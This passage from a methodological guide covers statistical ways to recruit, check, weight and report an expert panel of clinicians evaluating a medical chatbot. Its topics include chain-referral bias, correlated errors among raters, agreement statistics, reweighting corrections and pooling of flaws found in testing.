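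*Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (Crawford, Aronow and colleagues, 2015) defines the two explanations separately. It measures homophily as the correlation, across pairs of people, between knowing each other and sharing a characteristic. Preferential recruitment is the extent to which people recruit others like themselves more often than they would by choosing at random from their available contacts. The distinction matters because more varied seeds can reduce the effect of homophily but do little about nominators who favor contacts like themselves.

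The proof that the records can't separate homophily from preference is fairly simple. Suppose a clinician says she has ten eligible contacts, and the records show three of them: the colleague who nominated her and the two people she nominated. The other seven could all be close to the developer or all distant, and the records would be the same. Crawford and colleagues show that different ways of filling in the missing ties produce different values for both. An exact answer is possible only if the records already include practically every tie around the participants, which almost never happens.

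They then tested how much this matters in a survey of 527 people who injected drugs in Hartford, Connecticut. Participants also named the other drug injectors they knew. Researchers matched these names across interviews with the help of aliases, photographs, addresses and local outreach workers, which gave a network of 2,626 people.

In the full network, homophily by gender was 0.009 and preferential recruitment was 0.004. From the recruitment records alone, homophily could have been anywhere from −0.08 to 0.10, and preferential recruitment anywhere from −0.19 to 0.53. The correlation for homophily is always small in a network where most people don't know one another, so its sign matters more than its size. Because the range for homophily includes both positive and negative values, the records could not even show whether people tended to know others of their own gender.

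Health researchers still publish such figures. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* reports "recruitment homophily" of 1.10 to 1.48 for age groups in rural American areas. These figures fairly describe who recruited whom, but they don't show who knew whom. *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations based on respondent-driven sampling* reports simulations in which samples reproduced a network's gender homophily accurately on average when participants chose contacts at random, but overstated it by 15 per cent when participants favoured their own gender.

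To separate the two, an organiser needs to know who each nominator's eligible contacts are, including those she didn't name, and which of them are close to the developer. In Hartford, collecting this information took photographs and fieldwork. For experts, much of it is already public. The organiser can look up the nominators' co-authors and colleagues, and compare the share who are close to the developer with the share among the nominees. If 70 per cent of the contacts and 86 per cent of the nominees are close to the developer, the nominators probably favoured such people.

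Co-author lists work best for researchers, since many nurses and family doctors publish nothing. The lists also leave out friends and former classmates, so they measure homophily only among co-authors, which may be stronger or weaker than homophily in the wider circle from which people draw their nominations.

### How many independent judgements 30 experts provide

Ties between members matter mainly because connected people may make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of $n$ experts scores a chatbot answer with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average score is

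$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the experts' individual errors, and the second from the errors they share. If the errors were independent, the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ experts would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements,

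$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 30 experts and a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number of independent experts is about 3.1. As the panel size $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so adding more experts with the same correlation cannot raise it above about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 30 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
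| 0.05 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that their precision has an upper bound. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgements are needed. At a correlation of 0.3, it takes 21 experts to match three independent ones, and no panel, however large, could match four.

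The formula assumes that all experts are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. It also covers only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If all 30 clinicians scored every answer half a point too high, a correlation calculated across answers would not show it, and adding similar clinicians would not correct it. The organiser has to check the panel's average error separately. The formula is also unsuited to a search for flaws, in which one tester's discovery counts even if the other 29 missed it.

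### Estimating the correlation from known answers

The organiser can't calculate $\rho$ from the experts' verdicts alone. Two good clinicians will both approve sound answers and reject dangerous ones, so their verdicts will be strongly correlated even if their few mistakes are unrelated. She also needs some answers whose right verdict is known.

The organiser could use the same mix of sound answers and planted errors as in the proposed test of close and distant clinicians. The panel would grade the answers without knowing which contained errors. She would record a 1 for each answer a clinician graded wrongly and a 0 for each one graded correctly, calculate the correlation between each pair of clinicians' records, and average the correlations over all 435 pairs. She should run this trial before the main evaluation, while she can still change the panel.

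*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this method to nine AI models acting as judges. The models classified the relationship between two sentences in 1,000 cases, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Some of that correlation could have arisen because certain cases were hard for all the models. Kohli therefore shuffled each model's errors among cases of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell to 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.39. The estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 cases. Clinicians would probably need more cases if they made fewer mistakes than the models, which were wrong about a third of the time.

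Human experts also share errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels that had each answered at least ten numerical questions with known answers. The experts gave a range of likely values for each question, and Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's range. The average correlation between experts on this measure was also 0.39. If the same figure applied to errors on the chatbot panel, its 30 members would be worth about 2.4 independent ones, although forecasting a quantity is a different task from grading medical advice. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) analysed all the studies in a large Dutch database and found that, where experts' judgements were correlated, statistical models that accounted for the correlation made better forecasts.

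Experts' errors can be highly correlated even when the experts have few ties to one another. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, emphasise the overlap in the information experts use. Two doctors on opposite sides of the country may make the same mistake because they follow the same outdated guideline. The organiser should therefore measure both the ties between panel members and the correlation between their errors.

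An average can also hide a small group whose members make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. When errors were mostly confined to a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. The organiser should therefore check the correlation for each pair as well as the average. If the clinicians who make the same mistakes also share an employer or a nominator, that connection is a likely cause.

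*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, used a measure that is easier to explain to people who don't know statistics. The measure compares the accuracy of the majority vote in every possible committee of three participants with the accuracy expected if members' errors were independent. If three clinicians are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. If real committees from the panel are right only 84 per cent of the time, shared errors have lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

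### Agreement and accuracy

A panel's unanimous agreement is weaker evidence when its members tend to make the same errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. The chance that 14 independent advisers would all be wrong was about one in 20 million. When the underlying scores that determined their answers had a correlation of 0.5, the chance rose to about one in 70. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 cases and wrong on 9 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

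Cooke found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed more with the rest of their panel tended to be more accurate when the panel's members were generally good at judging their own uncertainty, and less accurate when the members were generally poor at it. An organiser can't tell from agreement alone which kind of panel she has.

However, experts whose errors are correlated can still be good judges. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading AI models from different companies, which were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority answer was right 93.3 per cent of the time. A mixed group of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority answer was right 91.5 per cent of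 the time. Replacing skilled clinicians with less skilled ones just to reduce the correlation could therefore make the panel worse.

### If the panel fails the check

The simplest remedy is to replace some members, as long as the organiser doesn't choose the replacements herself. For example, she could set the limit of six members per seed in advance and draw lots to decide who leaves if a chain exceeds it. The next people on the reserve list would take their places. This works only if the reserves come from outside the same circle. If 22 members are close to the developer and there should be nine, drawing a new panel is easier.

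When the experts are hard to replace, the organiser can recruit a second panel from different seeds. *Understanding recruitment* describes a health survey that used two recruitment chains with differently chosen seeds. Sex workers tended to recruit one another in one chain but not the other. For four characteristics, the confidence intervals from the two samples overlapped barely or not at all. Two expert panels could differ as much, and the organiser would learn this only by recruiting both.

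Recruiting from a second circle can also add more information than recruiting more members from the first. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a circle. Thirty experts from one circle then provide as much information as 3.1 independent judgements, while 15 from each of two circles provide as much as 5.8 if errors in one circle are unrelated to errors in the other. If errors have a correlation of 0.1 between the circles, the figure is still 4.5. The two groups should work separately so that the organiser can check whether they reach the same verdict before combining their scores.

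If only one circle has the necessary skills, or there is no time to recruit again, the organiser can keep the panel and make narrower claims from its results. "Clinicians consider the chatbot's advice safe" would become "30 clinicians, 22 of them with ties to the developer or its partner hospitals, considered the advice safe". If the panel was looking for flaws, she can still report every flaw it found, but she should not present the fact that it found no others as evidence that the chatbot is safe.

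## Collecting, correcting and reporting the panel's judgements

Suppose the organiser has to keep the panel that grew from two close seeds, with 22 close members and eight distant ones, because she has no time to recruit another. She can still decide how the 30 clinicians record their verdicts, how much each verdict counts and what to tell readers about the panel. Good choices can show that a panel is one-sided and correct some of its bias, but they can't add opinions that nobody on the panel holds.

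### Scores before discussion

Each clinician should score the chatbot's answers alone, with a short written reason, before the panel discusses them. Otherwise the first speaker may sway the rest, especially if he trained several of them. Discussion is still useful because the members know different things. Afterwards everyone scores the answers again in private, and the organiser keeps both sets of scores.

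If ten clinicians change their scores after a pharmacist points out a dangerous drug interaction, their second scores are probably better than their first. But if they change them because a well-known professor says he is comfortable with the answer, the first scores are probably more informative. The written reasons help an outsider tell which happened.

Clinicians may also disagree because the test question leaves something out. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Among cases that other physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty, the rate was 28.0 per cent where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4 per cent where only the medicine itself was uncertain, and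 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty.

If a question doesn't say how far the patient lives from a hospital, clinicians may imagine different patients. The organiser can add the distance, or ask the panel to judge only whether the chatbot should have asked for it. Neither change will remove most disagreements, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

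The study also found that differences in how lenient the physicians were overall explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgements, while 81.8 per cent was specific to the case. Recruitment could still matter, because that 81.8 per cent includes any tendency of some physicians to judge certain kinds of case differently, and a shared outlook would appear there. For example, a clinician who readily accepts advice to wait at home may be strict about drug doses. All 186 physicians also worked on the same project, so the study can't show how physicians recruited in another way would have judged the answers.

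Individual raters can differ much more. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three people judged the same 50 AI responses and found 54, 52 and 70 per cent of them appropriate. The first two were the study's author and a clinician, who agreed on 47 of the 50. Using only those two raters would have produced a low score and excellent agreement.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) also had three raters, one consistently generous and one consistently severe. It attributes the difference to the raters' different ideas of good care, and warns that averaging such ratings can produce a number that matches no expert's judgement. An average of three out of five could mean that 30 clinicians find an answer mediocre, or that 15 find it excellent and 15 find it dangerous. The organiser should therefore publish the full spread of scores.

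### Calibration tests, agreement figures and majority votes

Forum AI, which selects experts for open-mindedness as well as knowledge, starts its procedure for collecting their judgements with practice cases. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, every candidate works through some cases with agreed scores and some that are deliberately ambiguous. The company looks for thorough and disciplined reasoning, not for answers that match its own.

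This is a sensible test, but the result depends on who marks it. A marker who thinks chatbots should sometimes tell patients to wait may find a short argument for that view clear and a short argument against it careless. An organiser who uses the test should hide the candidates' names from the markers, choose markers who disagree with one another, and publish how many close and how many distant candidates failed.

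In Forum AI's tests of how AI models handle news, two experts then labelled the same material without seeing each other's answers. The company measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The experts reached 0.83 when they classified the sources an AI model cited, 0.69 when they decided whether a state controlled the outlet, and 0.72 when they judged political neutrality. On the direction of any political lean they reached 0.65, just below the company's own minimum of 0.67.

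These are respectable figures for difficult judgements, and the experts had not helped to write the standards they applied. But two people from the same circle can agree because they share an assumption. Forum AI also revises its standards when agreement is low, so a high alpha may show only that the rules are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. The company calculated its margins of error by repeatedly resampling the items, so they show how the result might change with different news answers but not with different experts.

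A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. Deeper disagreements between reasonable experts go to a larger group, which decides by majority vote if it still can't agree. Forum AI concedes that giving every item a single label hides ambiguity that may matter, and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

The loss is greater because the company uses these labels to build automated judges. A chatbot answer that 16 clinicians approved and 14 rejected would enter the data as "safe", and an automated judge could then apply the narrow majority's view to thousands of other answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) report that their AI judge, trained on physicians' scores, gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis. They suspect that it had learned the physicians' leniency.

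They also suggest putting such copying to good use by training separate judges on the scores of different groups, such as generalists and specialists, and comparing the results. The chatbot's organiser could train one judge on the close clinicians' scores and another on the distant clinicians', then examine the answers on which the two judges differ. This would extend the eight distant clinicians' opinions to many more answers, but it would add no information about distant clinicians who weren't on the panel.

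When the panel is divided on a verdict, the organiser should publish the vote and let the minority write its own statement, because the majority may weaken the objection when summarising it. For example, they may change "this patient could die before the pharmacy opens" to "some members raised concerns about access".

### High agreement on easy answers

Raters can agree on nearly every answer and still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose two clinicians each approve 95 of 100 answers and flag five as dangerous, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would make them agree on about 90.5, because both approve almost everything. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

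$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

The low figure is a useful warning here, since eight of the nine answers that either clinician flagged are in dispute.

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two raters gave identical scores to 98.2 per cent of 110 chatbot answers on the clinical measures, but a version of kappa was only 0.49, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to one. Almost all the answers received the same score, so the data give little evidence of whether the raters would agree on which answers were dangerous.

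A high average can hide the same problem. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians approved of 65 per cent of AI answers for completeness and 79 per cent for clarity, but the correlation between raters was close to zero on both measures. Either the clinicians liked different answers, or the answers were too similar in quality for the ratings to correlate. To find out which, the organiser could plant errors in some answers and check whether the clinicians flag the same ones.

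### Members who leave and members who return

Clinicians who dislike the chatbot, or the way the company runs the evaluation, may be the first to stop responding. In *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine*, 22 of the 30 invited specialists completed all their ratings. The study reports both numbers, so readers can work out how much the missing eight might have changed a result. For example, if 15 of 22 panellists approved a chatbot, the approval rate would be 68 per cent, but with the other eight voting it could have been anywhere from 50 to 77 per cent.

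If people leave after they have started, the organiser can use their early scores to narrow that range. If those who left had rated 45 per cent of the first 20 answers safe, and those who stayed had rated 70 per cent of the same answers safe, the panel would have lost some of its more critical members. She should keep the scores of those who left, ask them why they left and report the difference.

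Repeat invitations can bias a panel in the same way. A fair panel might reject the wait-at-home advice by 18 to 12. For the next evaluation, the company might invite back all 12 members who accepted the advice but only nine of the 18 who objected, perhaps because the others seemed difficult to work with. If it fills the nine empty places at random from the profession, in which 40 per cent accept the advice, the new panel would on average approve it by about 16 to 14. The professional body that holds the money could prevent this by choosing the returning members by lottery as well.

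### Weighting by number of contacts

After collecting the scores, the organiser can try to correct for how panel members were recruited. The best-known correction for respondent-driven sampling is RDS-II, which Erik Volz and Douglas Heckathorn published in 2008. It gives less weight to people with many contacts, because they had more ways of entering the sample.

Beaudry and Gile (2020), in *Correcting for differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data using ego-network information*, treat recruitment as a walk through a network in which all ties are mutual and each person picks one contact at random. Suppose the chance that the walk is at person $i$ is proportional to $d_i$, the number of contacts $i$ has. Each of those contacts has a $1/d_i$ chance of being picked next, so $d_i$ cancels and the walk is equally likely to cross any tie in the network. The chance that it arrives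 at person $j$ is then proportional to the number of $j$'s ties. In the long run, someone with 40 contacts is four times as likely to be picked as someone with ten.

RDS-II reverses this by weighting each person by one divided by degree:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the person's answer and $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average for the population. Suppose a different panel has 20 hospital consultants with 40 eligible contacts each, who rate 80 per cent of the chatbot's answers safe, and ten family doctors with ten contacts each, who rate 50 per cent safe. The plain average is 70 per cent. RDS-II gives

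$$\frac{20 \times 0.8/40 + 10 \times 0.5/10}{20/40 + 10/10} = \frac{0.9}{1.5} = 60\%$$

The correction is right if the consultants are overrepresented only because they know more people. It does not adjust for the two close seeds in the running example. If close and distant clinicians each have 20 eligible contacts, everyone gets the same weight and the estimate doesn't change, even though close clinicians fill 22 places instead of nine.

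The weights also depend on how many contacts people report. A nurse who forgets two of her four eligible contacts doubles her weight. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling Prevalence Estimators Using Real-World Reported Network Degree*, Avery and Rotondi (2023) simulated networks of 20,000 people using the contact numbers that participants in real studies had reported. Estimates varied more than in networks with the tidier numbers researchers usually use in simulations, and the confidence intervals missed the true value more often.

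Newer methods account for each person entering the sample only once. This could help when a panel includes a large part of a small field. However, these methods require the population size, and Avery and Rotondi found that the estimates can be biased when researchers don't know it.

### When the plain average does better

Correcting for degree can make an estimate worse. Nesterko and Blitzstein (2018), in *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, drew samples of 300 from simulated networks of 1,000 or 3,000 people and compared RDS-II, which corrects for degree, with the plain average. When connected people tended to have similar values of the measured trait, the plain average did better in every setting.

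In one typical comparison, its mean squared error (the average of the squared differences from the truth) was 14.5, against 46.5 for RDS-II. In these networks, people with middling values had the most contacts and were the most representative, but RDS-II gave them less weight than poorly connected people at the extremes.

The result reversed when people with high values had more contacts. The chains then reached too many of them, and in a similar comparison RDS-II reduced the error from 4.1 to 0.2. So the correction helps if well-connected experts hold different opinions only because they are well connected, and it can do harm if opinion and degree are related in some other way. An organiser who can't tell which applies should publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures. Nesterko and Blitzstein studied only a few artificial kinds of network, so the errors they found don't predict how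 large the error would be on an expert panel.

The usual margins of error for RDS-II are also much too narrow. Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015), in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, simulated recruitment in 215 real networks from American schools and universities. In the schools, one standard formula understated the variance by about 85 per cent, so a stated margin of ten percentage points should have been about 26. At the universities, 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of first-year students contained the true value only about 37 per cent of the time.

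The formula assumes that the group a recruit belongs to depends only on the recruiter's group. But some close clinicians may know almost nobody outside the company's circle, while others work with distant colleagues every day. Verdery and colleagues give an invented example with such hidden subgroups, in which a sample of 100 is only as informative as about five people drawn at random. A calculation that ignores the subgroups puts that figure at about 32.

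Researchers can't reliably tell from their sample whether the variance estimate is accurate. Every complete network that Verdery and colleagues could test violated the assumption, but many samples from those networks passed the test. The estimated variance was about as inaccurate in the samples that failed as in those that passed.

### Correcting for whom people prefer to nominate

RDS-II also assumes that people nominate their contacts at random. *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators* (Tomas and Gile, 2010) compared five ways of analysing chain samples, including the plain average. All five gave biased results when participants preferred to recruit from one group, and none was consistently the best.

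To correct for such preferences, researchers need to know whom each person could have nominated. In an earlier version of the running example, 70 per cent of a close clinician's contacts were close, but she named close clinicians 86 per cent of the time, so she was about 2.6 times as likely to name each close contact as each distant one. Beaudry and Gile estimate a ratio like this from the sample and use it to recalculate how likely each participant was to take part.

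Their method handles one kind of preference at a time. A clinician may prefer people who are close to the company, senior and from her own hospital, all at once. Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, extended the method to several preferences. In their model, the chance that person $i$ recruits contact $j$ is

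$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_{ij}\beta}}{\sum_l e^{x_{il}\beta}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ lists the characteristics of the contact and of their relationship, $\beta$ says how much each one matters, and the sum covers all of $i$'s contacts. The researchers choose the $\beta$ that best explains who recruited whom. They then give less weight to people whom the model makes likely to be recruited.

In simulations with strong homophily and strong preferences, where the true figure was about 16 per cent, the typical error was 15.3 percentage points with RDS-II, 6.6 with the correction for a single preference, and 4.3 with the best version of the new method. When participants chose at random, the new method still did better than RDS-II, but no better than the correction for a single preference. In networks with homophily, every method's confidence intervals became less reliable as preferences grew stronger.

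The simulations made the method's task easier in two ways. First, the seeds came from the distribution that the model assumes, so no simulation started only with people close to the company. Second, the researchers knew which preferences were at work. When they analysed a real survey of 375 Venezuelans in Chile, they had only counts of each participant's contacts by age group and gender, so they had to invent plausible individual contacts. They also corrected inconsistent contact numbers for 48 participants.

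A panel of 30 with two seeds contains only 28 nominations, which are too few to estimate several preferences reliably. The method is better suited to a survey of several hundred experts.

### Reweighting close and distant experts

The simplest correction for the chatbot panel ignores the chains and uses the groups. Suppose the 22 close members rate 80 per cent of the chatbot's answers safe on average, and the eight distant members rate 50 per cent safe. The plain average is

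$$\frac{22 \times 0.80 + 8 \times 0.50}{30} = 72\%$$

Close clinicians fill 73 per cent of the places, although they make up 30 per cent of the profession. Post-stratification reweights the groups in a sample to match their shares of the target population:

$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 59\%$$

Each close member now counts as about 0.4 of a person and each distant member as about 2.6. If the company had promised not to release the chatbot unless the panel rated at least 70 per cent of its answers safe, the correction would reverse the decision.

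The price is precision, because most of the result now comes from eight people. If members' scores vary equally in both groups and their errors are independent, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} \approx 15$$

where $w_i$ is each member's weight. The reweighted panel is about as precise as 15 clinicians drawn at random. If individual clinicians' figures typically differ from their group's average by 20 percentage points, the margin of error grows from about seven points to about ten. Errors that members share would make it wider still.

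The 30 per cent is an estimate. The organiser tried to measure the share by questionnaire, but some groups may have been more likely to reply than others, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18 to 46 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for several illustrative values.

| Assumed share of close clinicians | Answers rated safe | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 55% | 12 |
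| 24% | 57% | 13 |
| 30% | 59% | 15 |
| 36% | 61% | 18 |
| 46% | 64% | 22 |

Every corrected figure is well below the uncorrected 72 per cent, so the organiser can say with some confidence that the panel's recruitment inflated the result, though not by exactly how much.

A larger danger is that the eight distant members are unusual. All of them arrived through chains that started with the company's acquaintances, so they may like medical technology more than other distant clinicians do. If distant clinicians in general would rate only 35 per cent of the answers safe, the true figure for the profession would be

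$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.35 \approx 49\%$$

Reweighting would then have removed only a little more than half of the error. The organiser can test for this by drawing a few distant clinicians from the professional register and paying them to grade a few of the same answers. If they grade much more harshly than the eight on the panel, no choice of population share will fix the estimate.

She should also avoid dividing the panel into many small groups. A panel that matched the earlier quota plan would have 11 distant nurses among its 30 members. If the real panel had only two, each would count as 5.5 people, and poor judgement by one of them could move the final result by several points.

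### Missing groups and influential nominators

No weight can restore a group with no members on the panel, because there is nothing to multiply. The organiser can still calculate how far the group could move the result. If a missing group makes up a share $g$ of the population and the estimate for everyone else is $p$, the true figure $P$ must satisfy

$$(1-g)p \le P \le (1-g)p + g$$

The lower limit assumes that the missing people would reject every answer, and the upper limit that they would approve every one. If 59 per cent is the right figure for everyone except clinicians in remote areas, who make up 5 per cent of the profession, the overall figure lies between 56 and 61 per cent. If the missing group made up 20 per cent of the profession, the range would be 47 to 67 per cent.

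A missing group can matter even when the range for the average is narrow. Including remote clinicians might change the overall figure by only two points, but they might also be the only people who know which answers would harm patients in remote areas. The organiser should report that nobody with experience of remote practice checked the answers for this harm.

She can also use the recruitment records to check the corrected result by removing one nominator at a time, along with everyone recruited directly or indirectly through that person, and recalculating. Suppose the two seeds' chains each contain 11 close and four distant members, and the close members of both chains rate 80 per cent of the answers safe. The distant members rate 35 per cent safe in the first chain and 65 per cent in the second, which gives the average of 50 per cent for distant members overall.

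| Members included | Corrected share rated safe |
|---|---|
| Both chains | 59% |
| First chain only | 49% |
| Second chain only | 70% |

The 59 per cent would then combine the results of two very different groups of distant clinicians. The organiser should publish all three figures and try to find out why the groups differ. If all three had been close to 59 per cent, that would be reassuring about these two chains but not about the seeds, because the company's head of clinical safety knew both seeds.

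With more chains and recruits, she could use a bootstrap, which estimates a margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data. Reinoso and colleagues use a version that draws recruiters at random and keeps them together with the people they recruited, which preserves some of the resemblance between them. It has the same limitation, because resampling the company's acquaintances can't show what results other seeds would have led to.

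### Giving accurate experts more weight

Roger Cooke, who measured how often experts on 40 panels made the same mistakes, is best known for a method that weights experts by their performance. Experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the analysts know. On questions without known answers, experts whose ranges were narrow and usually contained the true value get more weight, and the poorest performers may get none.

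For clinicians, the organiser could reuse the scores from the trial with planted errors. If clinicians err independently, and are equally good at recognising sound and dangerous answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A clinician who is right 90 per cent of the time would get a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time would get 0.4. It would take six of the less accurate clinicians to outvote the more accurate one.

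Scores on a short test depend heavily on luck, however. On 20 answers, a clinician whose true accuracy is 80 per cent could easily score from 65 to 95 per cent. On 200 answers, her score would usually be within about six points of 80. The test also favours people who agree with whoever decided the right answers. If the company's own medical staff wrote them, performance weights could count agreement with the company's assumptions as skill.

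Performance weights are most useful when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a dose is dangerous. They don't help to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for fewer unnecessary visits. They are also wrong for estimating what the profession thinks, because clinicians who make more mistakes are still part of the profession.

If the panel has to both judge facts and represent the close and distant groups, the organiser can weight members by accuracy within each group and then combine the groups in fixed proportions. Without fixed proportions, a few highly accurate close clinicians could again leave the distant ones with little or no influence on the result.

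### Pooling the flaws

The organiser should not use any of these weights when the panel is searching for flaws. If one of 30 testers gets the chatbot to tell a patient with signs of a stroke to wait until morning, an average would show only that 3 per cent of testers found a problem. Instead, the organiser should combine everyone's findings into one list, merge duplicates and ask someone outside the finder's circle to reproduce each flaw.

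Different testers are useful here even when there are few of them. Suppose each distant clinician has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw and each close clinician has a 1 per cent chance. Thirty close clinicians would find it only 26 per cent of the time. The panel with 22 close and eight distant members would find it with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{22} \times 0.80^{8} \approx 87\%$$

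Pooling preserves that discovery, whereas a majority vote on whether the flaw was typical could bury it.

Organisers can estimate how many flaws remain by using a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 of those flaws were found by both teams, the estimated total is $40 \times 30/20 = 60$. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain.

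But teams from the same circle look in the same places. If both teams had found 28 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be about 43, of which they had found 42. The search would look almost complete because both teams had missed the same things. The organiser should make this calculation only with teams that worked separately and came from different circles, and treat even that estimate as a minimum.

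A flaw's severity and its frequency are separate questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, raters' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the raters may not have distinguished between the two. The panel can judge severity, but a random sample of real conversations is a better guide to frequency than the opinions of people who were trying to make the chatbot fail.

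### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to repeat the corrections or try different ones. In a small field, a list of who nominated whom could embarrass people or identify them, so the organiser can replace names with codes and let the professional body keep the key. With that protection, she should publish:

- the target population, the eligibility rules and the number of candidates who failed any calibration test
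- the seeds, who chose them and whether they were close to the developer
- who nominated whom, and how many members trace back to each seed
- how many people refused, dropped out or returned from an earlier panel, separately for close and distant experts where possible
- members' ties to the developer and to one another, with the date on which the organiser checked them
- private scores from before and after the discussion, divided votes and minority statements
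- the raw result for each group, such as 80 per cent from 22 close members and 50 per cent from eight distant ones
- the corrected result, the population shares and weights behind it, and the results under other plausible shares
- the result without each nominator's chain, and the limits for any missing group
- every confirmed flaw, unless publishing it would help someone cause harm, and the subjects that nobody tested
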